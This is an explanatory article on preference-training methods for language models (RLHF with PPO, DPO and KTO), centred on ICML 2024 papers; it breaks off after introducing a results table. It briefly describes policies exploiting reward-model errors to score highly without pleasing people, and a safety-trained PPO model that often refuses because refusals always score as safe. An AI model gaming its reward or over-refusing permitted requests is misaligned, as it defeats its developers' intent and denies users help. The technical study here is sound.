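# Preference optimization and alternatives to RLHF at ICML 2024

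## How language models are trained on human preferences

Preference optimization trains a language model on judgments about answers, usually of the form "this one is better than that one", to make the model more useful to people. It starts after the model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the judgments, then adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers high scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook last revised in September 2026, places preference training after imitation of example answers and before reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result.

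By early 2024, practice had split between two methods. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) reported that the most successful products, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, were trained using reward models and a reinforcement learning algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). On academic benchmarks, the best results often came from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. DPO may have achieved the same results with less computation, or researchers may have been running PPO badly. Distinguishing between these explanations requires some technical background, most of which applies to both methods.

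### Imitation, then comparison

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline that OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into a set of models called InstructGPT, and much of the later work follows it. The pipeline begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good responses to sample prompts and the model learns to imitate them one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The SFT data for InstructGPT covered about 13,000 prompts. Trainers usually keep a frozen copy of the resulting model, called the reference model, to measure how far later training moves the model away from it.

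Imitation gives the model a response to copy, but no information about which responses are worse. Good demonstrations also take effort to write, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgments are often easier to collect. This is why models are also trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, so a single ranking could yield up to 36 pairs.

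Every method below has to learn from noisy preference labels. Ouyang and colleagues' trained labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so two people with the same instructions disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons.

### From comparisons to a score

A pair says which response won, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each response. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

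P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change these predictions, because they depend only on the gap. DPO relies on this property. The model also assumes that scores can represent people's preferences, but no set of scores can reproduce the choices of a crowd that tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

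A reward model is a language model modified so that its last layer outputs a single score. Training minimizes −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one, so the loss falls as the model scores the preferred response further above the rejected one. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and comparisons on 33,000 prompts. In a cross-validation test, such models predicted the choices of labelers in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of new labelers 69.6% of the time. That is close to how often the labelers agreed with one another.

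A reward model grades the language model's answers in place of people, and it can grade as many as the training run produces. People could in principle grade the answers directly, but *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) says they cannot supply enough feedback before every round of training.

### The RLHF objective

From here on the language model goes by its reinforcement learning name, the policy, written π: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

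expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it. For each response sampled from the policy, the response's probability under the policy is divided by its probability under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithms of these ratios, and it is zero when the two distributions match. The setting β controls how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model.

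The penalty is used because the reward model only approximates human preferences. It was trained on a particular range of responses, and its scores become less reliable further outside that range. Without the penalty, the policy can produce text that gets high scores from the reward model but not from people. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty also preserves variety, because the policy may otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

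### One step of PPO

A language model generates text by choosing discrete tokens, so trainers can't simply differentiate the reward through the sampled response. They use reinforcement learning instead, traditionally an algorithm called PPO. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games.

The current policy generates a response to each prompt in a batch (512 prompts for InstructGPT). The reward model scores each response without human labeling, and the trainer subtracts the KL penalty. *Back to Basics* (2024) explains that each token is treated as one action. The final token's reward includes the reward model's score, while each earlier token's reward is only its own share of the penalty.

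That leaves a problem of credit. A response may run to hundreds of tokens and get one grade at the end, so which tokens earned it? PPO trains another network, the value network, to predict from the prompt and the text so far how much reward is still to come. The advantage of a token is, roughly, the reward that followed minus the reward the value network expected. Say the network expects 0.4 at some point in the response, and the rewards from there on add up to 0.9. The advantage is +0.5, and training should make that token more likely. (Implementations usually blend this calculation with shorter-range predictions, which makes the estimate less noisy.)

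Then comes the update. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. With advantage A, PPO maximizes

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" holds ρ inside the stated range. With ε at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops earning credit once its probability has risen by 20%. A token with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. If an update has pushed a token in the wrong direction, the formula leaves the full correction in place. Finally the value network trains on the rewards that actually came in, and the next step begins with fresh responses.

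Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO with clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, which was negative only because training went very badly on one task.

The clip and the KL penalty both limit how far the policy moves. The clip limits how far it moves from the previous policy within one step, while the KL penalty limits its total distance from the reference model over the whole run.

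Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But RLHF requires a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value network, and the policy has to generate new text throughout training. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes RLHF as often slow, largely because of this sampling, and "quite unstable in practice".

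### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues kept the RLHF objective and asked what its best solution looks like. The derivation has three steps.

**1. Write down the optimal policy.** For any reward function r, the policy that maximizes the objective is the reference model, reweighted:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The optimal policy π_opt makes high-reward responses more likely and low-reward responses less likely, and the normalizing term Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. It is optimal because the objective for one prompt equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term doesn't depend on the policy π, and the KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when π equals π_opt.

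Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, each with probability 0.5 under the reference model, with rewards of 1 and 0, and let β be 0.5. The weights are 0.5 × e² ≈ 3.69 and 0.5 × e⁰ = 0.5. Dividing by their sum, 4.19, shows that the optimal policy produces the better response about 88% of the time and the worse one about 12%. Dropping the worse response would raise the expected reward from 0.88 to 1, but the KL divergence would rise from 0.33 to 0.69, and the objective would fall from about 0.72 to 0.65. A smaller β reduces the penalty for departing from the reference model. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy would produce the better response more than 99.9% of the time.

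Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. It is easy to compute when there are only two, but a real language model can produce far too many to sum over, so the formula is hard to use as it stands.

**2. Solve for the reward.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Any reward function can therefore be read off from its own optimal policy, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt.

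**3. Put this into the Bradley-Terry loss.** Bradley-Terry looks only at the gap between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both carry the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction cancels it. With the policy in training in place of the optimal one, the loss for a preference pair is

−log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

This is the reward model's earlier loss with the score replaced by β times a log-ratio, which is the policy's implied reward for a response. The formula uses only probabilities that the policy or the reference model can compute for text already in the dataset, so training becomes an ordinary classification problem.

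At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. Suppose that after some training the preferred response has a log-ratio of +2 (about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model) and the rejected response has a log-ratio of −1 (about 0.37 times as likely). With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, and the loss falls to −log σ(0.3), or about 0.554.

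Log-ratios of −1 and −4 would give the same margin and therefore the same loss. Because the loss depends only on the margin, it can fall even while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability then goes to other responses, possibly ones that no labeler saw.

Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, giving more weight to pairs that the implied rewards currently rank in the wrong order. In the example, this weight has fallen from 0.5 at the start to about 0.43. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weighting could make the model degenerate.

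Their 2023 experiments favoured DPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. In a direct comparison, human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. However, the models had at most 6 billion parameters. In the dialogue test, the only PPO model available, a public one, did no better than an untuned base model. As a rough proxy for PPO, they instead sampled 128 responses and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. The dialogue test therefore provides little evidence of how DPO would do against a carefully tuned PPO.

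Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that DPO needs no reward-model stage, value network or text generation during training. However, DPO trains the policy on offline data, meaning responses collected beforehand and perhaps written by another model, while PPO uses scores for responses the policy generates during training. The derivation of DPO shows that the two methods have the same optimum when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, but it does not guarantee that they produce the same policy after training on a limited set of pairs. Much of the 2024 debate was about the gap between this shared optimum and the results of actual training.

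### The 2024 conference

The International Conference on Machine Learning met in Vienna from 21 to 27 July 2024, and its papers appeared in PMLR's *Volume 235* (2024). The most relevant here are KTO, which replaces preference pairs with single responses labelled good or bad; Xu and colleagues' comparison of DPO with PPO; and work on training with newly generated responses from the policy itself, including a study by Tajwar and colleagues, the algorithm ReMax, and Nash learning from human feedback. The proceedings also contain other variants. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) deals with machine translation. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) moves the optimization from whole answers to individual tokens. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues,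 2024) trains a model to tell its own earlier answers apart from human-written ones.

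## Training on good-or-bad labels with KTO

DPO removed the reward model but kept the preference pairs. In much everyday feedback, a user simply approves of an answer or complains about it. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) trains on this kind of feedback. Each example consists of a prompt, one response and a label of desirable or undesirable.

Ethayarajh and colleagues expected good-or-bad labels to be a weaker signal than comparisons and hoped that having more of them would compensate. In their experiments, KTO did about as well as DPO or better, even when both methods trained on the same responses. They explain this with a theory of how people value gambles, but that explanation is harder to defend than the results.

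### Prospect theory and human-aware losses

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and extended in 1992, describes how people choose between uncertain outcomes. A gamble that pays $100 with 80% probability and nothing otherwise is worth $80 on average, yet a person might take a certain $60 instead. According to the theory, people judge an outcome z by its distance from a reference point z₀, such as the wealth they already have:

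v(z) = (z − z₀)^α for gains, and v(z) = −λ(z₀ − z)^α for losses

In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiments, the median values were 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ. Because α is below 1, people are less sensitive to changes further from the reference point, so doubling a gain multiplies its value by only 1.84. A λ above 1 means that people are loss-averse, so losing $100 weighs 2.25 times as much as gaining $100. The full theory also covers how people misjudge probabilities, but KTO leaves that part out on the grounds that nobody sees a language model's full probability distribution.

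To carry the theory over to training, Ethayarajh and colleagues replace dollars with the implied reward, the log-ratio that also appears in DPO. They call a training loss "human-aware" if it is a linear function of

v( r(x, y) − average r over some set of reference examples )

where v never decreases and is concave for gains, meaning that it never gets steeper as gains grow. They prove that DPO and PPO-Clip, the clipped form of PPO, both belong to this class. For DPO the construction is short. Let v be log σ and let the rejected response be the reference point. The loss for a pair is then −v( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), which is the DPO loss. In PPO-Clip, the advantage supplies a reference point, the policy's own average result, and the clip flattens the curve. The proof for PPO-Clip is looser, since it relies on "implied" policy and reference distributions that exist but are not unique.

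The definition is broad enough that even a straight line satisfies it, and it doesn't require loss aversion. The theorem therefore shows that DPO and PPO-Clip have a certain general shape, but it provides much less evidence about whether they work because of human psychology.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether human-aware losses perform better than methods outside the class. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models with 7 to 30 billion on a combination of three public feedback datasets. GPT-4 then compared the helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness of each model's answers with those of the SFT targets, the answers that SFT would teach the model to imitate. At every size, two human-aware losses, DPO and a method they call offline PPO, did at least as well as two methods outside the class. The gap was statistically significant only for models with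 at least 13 billion parameters. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the value function because it included only two methods on each side, and they differed in many other ways.

Unlike the PPO described in the previous section, offline PPO generates no new responses and uses no reward model. Preferred responses get a reward of +1, rejected ones get −1, and the policy in the denominator of the clipped ratio never changes. Offline PPO matched DPO at every size except Llama-30B. This hinted that good-or-bad labels alone might be enough, and it led to KTO. The result is not evidence of how ordinary PPO compares with DPO.

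### The KTO loss

KTO starts from the log-ratio r = log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), here without β in front. The loss for one example is

λ_D · [ 1 − σ( β(r − z₀) ) ] if the response is desirable

λ_U · [ 1 − σ( β(z₀ − r) ) ] if it is undesirable

Ethayarajh and colleagues use the logistic function σ because the exponent in the original curve made training numerically unstable. The logistic function is also concave for gains and convex for losses, and a larger β makes it level off sooner. The weights λ_D and λ_U both default to 1.

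Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference point is 1. A desirable response with an implied reward of +2 is 1 above the reference point, so its loss is 1 − σ(0.1), or about 0.475. An undesirable response with an implied reward of −1 is 2 below it, so its loss is 1 − σ(0.2), or about 0.450. Training reduces both losses by making the desirable response more likely and the undesirable one less likely.

In theory, z₀ is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, but measuring it would require the slow sampling that DPO avoids. KTO instead estimates it within each batch by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts, averaging the log-ratios of these pairs, and replacing the average with zero if it is negative. The estimate is biased, but Ethayarajh and colleagues defend the bias as realistic because people give too much weight to outputs they have judged recently.

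z₀, estimated from the mismatched pairs, measures how much training has raised the probability of this sort of text whatever the prompt. A response counts as a gain only if its own probability has risen by more. But the trainer treats z₀ as a constant when computing the update, so z₀ affects the size of each update but not its direction. Unlike the KL penalty in RLHF, it can't pull a drifting policy back toward the reference model.

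The size of a KTO update is proportional to σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), where u = β(r − z₀). This factor peaks at 0.25 when u is 0 and falls to about 0.007 when u is 5 or −5. A response labeled "desirable" therefore has almost no effect on training if the policy has made it so unlikely that u is −5. DPO, by contrast, gives a pair with a margin of −5 a weight of 0.993, close to the maximum of 1. KTO's small update is better when the label is wrong, but if the label is right and the example is merely hard, the model may never learn it. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk of underfitting and suggest a lower β and more passes through the data.

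Real feedback is rarely balanced between good and bad. For n_D desirable and n_U undesirable examples, the KTO paper recommends choosing the weights λ_D and λ_U so that λ_D·n_D / (λ_U·n_U) falls between 1 and 4/3. With 1,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, λ_U stays at 1 and λ_D is set between 10 and 13.3. This range was found by trial, and on one dataset a 1:1 ratio worked best. The paper suggests a ratio below 1 may work better where avoiding bad outputs matters most, as in preventing toxic text.

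### How KTO compared with DPO

Most of the experiments started from preference pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair, labeling the preferred response desirable and the rejected one undesirable. They admit that this is naive, since both responses in a pair can be bad.

With GPT-4 again as the judge, SFT followed by KTO was competitive with SFT followed by DPO at every size of the Pythia and Llama models. The differences were larger without SFT. KTO alone beat DPO alone on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but the Pythia models showed no significant difference. The DPO models trained without SFT tended to ramble and invent whole conversations. Conciseness was one of GPT-4's criteria, so the rambling probably accounts for some of the gap.

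They also trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a model derived from Mistral-7B, for one pass over UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated judgments. The table gives scores on general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval), hard reasoning tasks (BBH) and questions in several languages (TydiQA). AlpacaEval 2 is a win rate judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

| Training | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
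|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 57.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 58.2 | 40.0 | 30.1 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 58.0 | 50.0 | 30.7 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at 0 | 58.5 | 49.5 | 30.7 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO with a log σ curve, as in DPO | 58.3 | 42.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
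| KTO with a straight line | 57.3 | 42.0 | 28.8 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 |

KTO's most striking result, a 13.5-point gain over DPO on GSM8K, isn't typical. Scores on MMLU and HumanEval barely changed, and on TydiQA KTO scored 5.3 points lower than DPO.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether KTO was still benefiting from data that had started out as pairs. They discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples before training Llama-7B, which left most undesirable responses without a partner. With the loss weights adjusted, KTO still beat DPO trained on the full set.

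A further test used Mistral-7B and OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's win rate against the SFT targets was 0.600, compared with 0.652 for KTO trained on all responses and 0.631 for KTO trained on only one response per prompt, which used 72% less data. The 90% intervals are about ±0.036, so DPO's overlaps both of KTO's, and these win rates alone don't show that KTO is better. In 214 comparisons for each model, however, human raters preferred KTO's answer to the SFT target 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1% of the time, a statistically significant difference.

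The conference version, *Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), contains the human evaluation and every score in the table. A November 2024 revision added newer models, but none of the figures here depend on them.

### Does prospect theory explain the results?

The last three rows of the table are ablations, in which Ethayarajh and colleagues changed one part of KTO at a time. Fixing the reference point at zero lowered the score by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH. The GSM8K drop may be noise. Every GSM8K score they report is a multiple of half a point, so the test probably had about 200 problems, and two equally good models could easily differ by 4 points on a test that small.

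The shape of the curve made a bigger difference. With log σ, the curve that DPO uses, KTO's scores fell to within 2.5 points of DPO's on GSM8K and within a point on everything else. So most of KTO's advantage on this dataset seems to come from the flattening on the loss side, which also makes KTO ignore examples it has badly wrong. A straight line brought BBH down to 6.1. Similarly, when Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024) adapted KTO to image generators in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, the S-shaped logistic curve worked better than a concave or convex one.

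Prospect theory predicts an S-shaped curve, but the standard statistical advice not to let outliers dominate when some labels are wrong also leads to one. The statistical explanation requires no assumptions about how people perceive text.

Loss aversion is a better test because it is more specific to the theory, and here the evidence counts against the theory. By default, KTO weights good and bad responses equally. When Ethayarajh and colleagues halved λ_D, bad responses counted twice as much as good ones, which is close to the human figure of 2.25. BBH dropped from 52.6 to 30.5 and GSM8K from 53.5 to 47.0, although HumanEval rose slightly. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also notes that KTO allows unequal weights but that its evaluation used equal ones.

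Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue that a model can fit people's preferences without maximizing their utility. Adding a constant to every response's score doesn't change the Bradley-Terry predictions, but if the value function is curved, it can move responses to a steeper or flatter part of the curve and so change their value. This holds mathematically as long as the reference point doesn't shift by the same amount. Whether it matters in practice depends on how accurately the curve describes readers, and Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that a value function for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different" from how people perceive the quality of text.

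### When the labels contradict each other

Their most concrete argument for KTO concerns disagreement. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, the other 40% prefer B, and the reference model produces A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. DPO's optimal policy satisfies

π(A) / π(B) = (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β) · (0.2 / 0.8)

At β = 1 the ratio is 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, so the policy produces B, the minority's choice, about 73% of the time. KTO's optimal policy with equal weights always produces A. This is because A is labeled "desirable" 60% of the time and "undesirable" 40% of the time, and the two labels have equally strong but opposite effects on a given response's probability. The net effect is always to raise A's probability and lower B's.

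The RLHF objective has the same optimum, so this result isn't specific to DPO. A 60–40 split implies a reward gap of only log 1.5, or about 0.41. At β = 1, that gap raises A's probability only from 20% to 27%, because the KL term keeps the policy close to the reference model. At β = 0.1, the value that Ethayarajh and colleagues used for both methods, the ratio of A's probability to B's becomes 1.5¹⁰ × 0.25, or about 14.4, and DPO produces A about 94% of the time. A becomes more likely than B when β falls below about 0.29.

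The problem can still arise at β = 0.1 if the vote is close. With a 51% majority for A and a reference model twice as likely to produce B as A, DPO's optimum produces B about 57% of the time. But it isn't obvious that the model should always produce A when the vote is that close. KTO's optimum gives the majority's choice all of the probability whether the majority is 51% or 99%, so it discards both the strength of the preference and the minority's view. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this rule conflicts with many theories of fairness and could make users' preferences more alike over time. Pairwise training isn't a safe alternative either. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that PPO-based RLHF and DPO both assume a single preference model, and that with diverse users it isn't clear that they satisfy people even on average.

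The theorem also does little to explain KTO's experimental results. It describes the optimum for two responses with conflicting votes on the same prompt, but in a dataset with one label per pair, conflicts occur only between different examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for feedback that is already binary, especially if it is unbalanced. For preference pairs, they expect DPO to do better when the data has little noise or contradiction, and KTO to do better when it has a lot. They conclude that no single loss is best in every setting.

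### Later tests and uses

Later comparisons support that conclusion. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on one kind of text and tested them on another. GPT-5-nano compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. In one setup, Llama-3.1-8B went through SFT on both Reddit posts and news articles, then preference training on Reddit posts alone. On news articles, DPO won 68.5% of comparisons and KTO won 55.4%. In another setup, where a larger model wrote the preferred summaries of news articles, KTO won 83.0% and DPO won 78.5%. Plain SFT on the larger model's summaries won 83.4%. The method of adapting the model to the new domain often mattered more than the choice of loss, although training on the larger model's outputs also made the responses less varied.

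Tests in narrower settings had similar results. *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) reports that KTO, DPO and three other methods all worked on emotional-support dialogue, and that some of them did better than DPO. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes KTO as effective in practice but notes that it adds a setting to tune; the paper's own method did better on a dialogue dataset. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual, partly because KTO tolerates unequal numbers of good and bad labels. Li and colleagues trained their image version on about 238,000 liked and 691,000 disliked images, and human judges preferred its pictures to those of a DPO-trained counterpart.

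KTO also isn't algebraically equivalent to DPO. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) checks whether published losses can be reduced to a standard form using algebra, and finds that DPO and several of its variants can be, but KTO can't. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats KTO and related methods as additional options that don't make RLHF obsolete.

In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), two of whom co-wrote KTO, address how people misjudge probabilities, the part of prospect theory that KTO left out. They accept that training on a model's own fresh responses can achieve better results than offline training with DPO or KTO, and propose that this is because fresh responses better match what people imagine the model might produce. To improve offline training, they modify losses such as KTO's by replacing the reference model with a recent copy of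 the policy every few steps and limiting each token's probability ratio to a fixed range before computing the loss.

On instruction-following with Llama3-8B-Instruct, online versions of the losses had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of the offline versions, and the two changes closed the gap. Most of the improvement came from refreshing the reference model. A simpler possible explanation for this is that the policy can move further in total when the reference model moves with it. Liu and colleagues call the match with online training an empirical regularity, not a guarantee, and it failed on data that was too improbable under the starting model.

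In Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*, Ethayarajh notes that GLM-5, a Chinese coding model, used a combination of online and humanline training. The training data came from a slightly older copy of the model, so this example doesn't show whether a fixed dataset would have been enough.

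## Whether DPO is better than PPO

KTO and DPO both avoid generating text during training. Xu and colleagues, who gave a talk on their paper at the conference, argued that this leaves DPO with a weakness that PPO lacks, and that PPO had done poorly on academic benchmarks because of how researchers ran it. They write in the abstract that PPO can surpass other alignment methods "in all cases", but their experiments support a narrower claim.

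### Responses outside the data

Their theorem compares the policies that each method could produce from a given dataset, assuming perfect optimization. Every PPO solution also minimizes the DPO loss, but some policies that minimize the DPO loss are not PPO solutions.

The derivation of DPO implies that PPO solutions minimize the DPO loss, because if the reward model has the lowest possible loss on the data, its optimal policy has the lowest possible DPO loss. So when PPO finds a bad policy by exploiting an error in the reward model, DPO could arrive at the same policy, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model.

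To show that the reverse fails, Xu and colleagues use an example with three possible responses and a single preference pair, in which y₁ beats y₂.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimizes the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy produces y₁ with probability a and y₂ with probability b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). This reaches its minimum of 0 when b is 0 and a isn't. A policy can therefore minimize the loss while producing y₃ 90% of the time, even though nobody has judged y₃ and the reference model never produces it. PPO can't learn such a policy, because the KL penalty for producing a response that the reference model never produces is infinite.

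The example depends on the reference model giving y₃ zero probability. A real language model gives every possible token, and therefore every response, a positive probability. Once the reference model gives y₃ any positive probability, a policy that favors y₃ is also the RLHF optimum for its own implied reward. If the reward model can represent that reward, the two sets of policies are the same. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove more generally that, under idealized conditions, RLHF and DPO have the same solution if their reward models and policies can express the same rewards.

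Xu and colleagues' conference slides illustrate this dependence. In their example, the reward model gives the three responses scores of 1, 0 and 10. It badly overrates y₃, and PPO avoids that response only because the reference model gives it zero probability. If the reference model instead produced y₃ once in a million times, the exact RLHF optimum would produce it almost every time with β at 0.1, the value they used in their experiments. In practice, PPO learns from responses that it samples and might never come across one that rare, but the theorem does not provide this protection.

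With one pair and no contradictory label, the reward model's loss also keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so no finite gap is best. DPO likewise reaches b = 0 only in the limit. Conflicting labels for the same pair would make the best gap finite. If y₁ won 90% of a large number of comparisons, for example, the best gap would be log 9, or about 2.2. But most preference datasets have only one label per pair, and long training can push the log-ratios to extremes. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Fisch and colleagues that DPO's implied rewards tend toward infinity, often leaving even the preferred responses with almost no probability.

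The part of the argument that still holds is about how training behaves. The DPO loss doesn't directly constrain responses outside the dataset, while PPO measures the KL penalty on the responses the policy currently produces. Xu and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks on a task with eight prompts and eight possible responses, using preference data that covered only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO still learned the best policy.

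### The safety experiments

For a more realistic test, they trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with over 30,000 comparisons and separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The preferred response in each pair was the more helpful one if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. The dataset's official evaluation models, which were not used in training, scored the results. Helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, the model released with the dataset.

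| Training | Helpfulness | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO from that model | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after further SFT on SafeRLHF's safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | −3.22 | 86.7% |
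| Iterative DPO, round 4 | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO after further SFT | 4.47 | 99.6% |

DPO did much better when the reference model had already learned to write responses like those in the preference data. The extra SFT raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points, while PPO's was already near the maximum. Similarly, on APPS, a set of programming problems, DPO solved 0.24% of the problems when it started from a pretrained 13-billion-parameter code model and 12.8% when it started from the SFT version. PPO solved 13.8% and 15.1% from the same two starting points.

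A later experiment partly supports this. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) reports win rates against the original instruction-tuned models on HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset. For a Qwen model, SFT on the new data raised DPO's win rate from 46.9% to 82.0%, but raised that of a method that trains directly on a reward only from 72.4% to 73.8%. SFT alone reached 79.0%, so it accounts for most of the 82.0%. For a Gemma model, SFT raised both methods' win rates by about 7 points, which doesn't suggest that DPO especially depends on it.

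Iterative DPO addresses the mismatch differently. In each round, Xu and colleagues sampled new responses, labeled them with a learned reward model, and ran DPO with the previous round's model as the reference. The safety rate reached 99.7% in the second round and 99.9% in the third, slightly above PPO's 99.5%. On Llama 1, iterative DPO reached 100.0% and PPO 98.6%. But iterative DPO stayed far less helpful than PPO on both models.

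In the final safety benchmark for Llama 2, plain DPO has a helpfulness of −2.86 and a safety rate of 95.8%. These figures match the variant trained without pairs of two safe responses, the ones whose labels depended on helpfulness. Removing those pairs cut DPO's helpfulness by more than 5 points, so the benchmark makes DPO look less helpful than it was with more of the data. With only the unsafe pairs removed, DPO was more helpful than PPO from the Alpaca model, although much less safe.

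PPO was also sensitive to these filters. Removing both kinds of pair lowered its helpfulness to −8.04 and its safety rate to 94.9%, both worse than DPO's. The model often declined to answer, since its reward model now scored only safety and a refusal is always safe. Judging by the figures, the PPO and DPO runs seem to have started from different SFT models, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that PPO beats DPO in every case.

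### Getting PPO to work

Xu and colleagues found three changes that improved PPO:

- **Advantage normalization** subtracts the average advantage in a batch from each advantage and divides by the standard deviation. The size of an update then depends less on the scale of the rewards, which in the programming tasks were 10 for a correct program and 0 for any other.
- **A large batch**, of 512 responses instead of 64, makes each update less noisy. On a hard programming task, a small batch may contain hardly any correct programs to learn from.
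- **A slowly updated reference model** follows the policy through an exponential moving average: each update moves the reference model's parameters a small way toward the policy's. The KL penalty then allows the policy to travel further from its starting point over a long run.

They added these one after another. The APPS columns give the percentage of problems for which at least one of five generated programs passed all the tests. The CodeContests column gives the same measure for a harder set of programming problems, but with 1,000 programs instead of five. The dialogue column gives the average score from a separate reward model.

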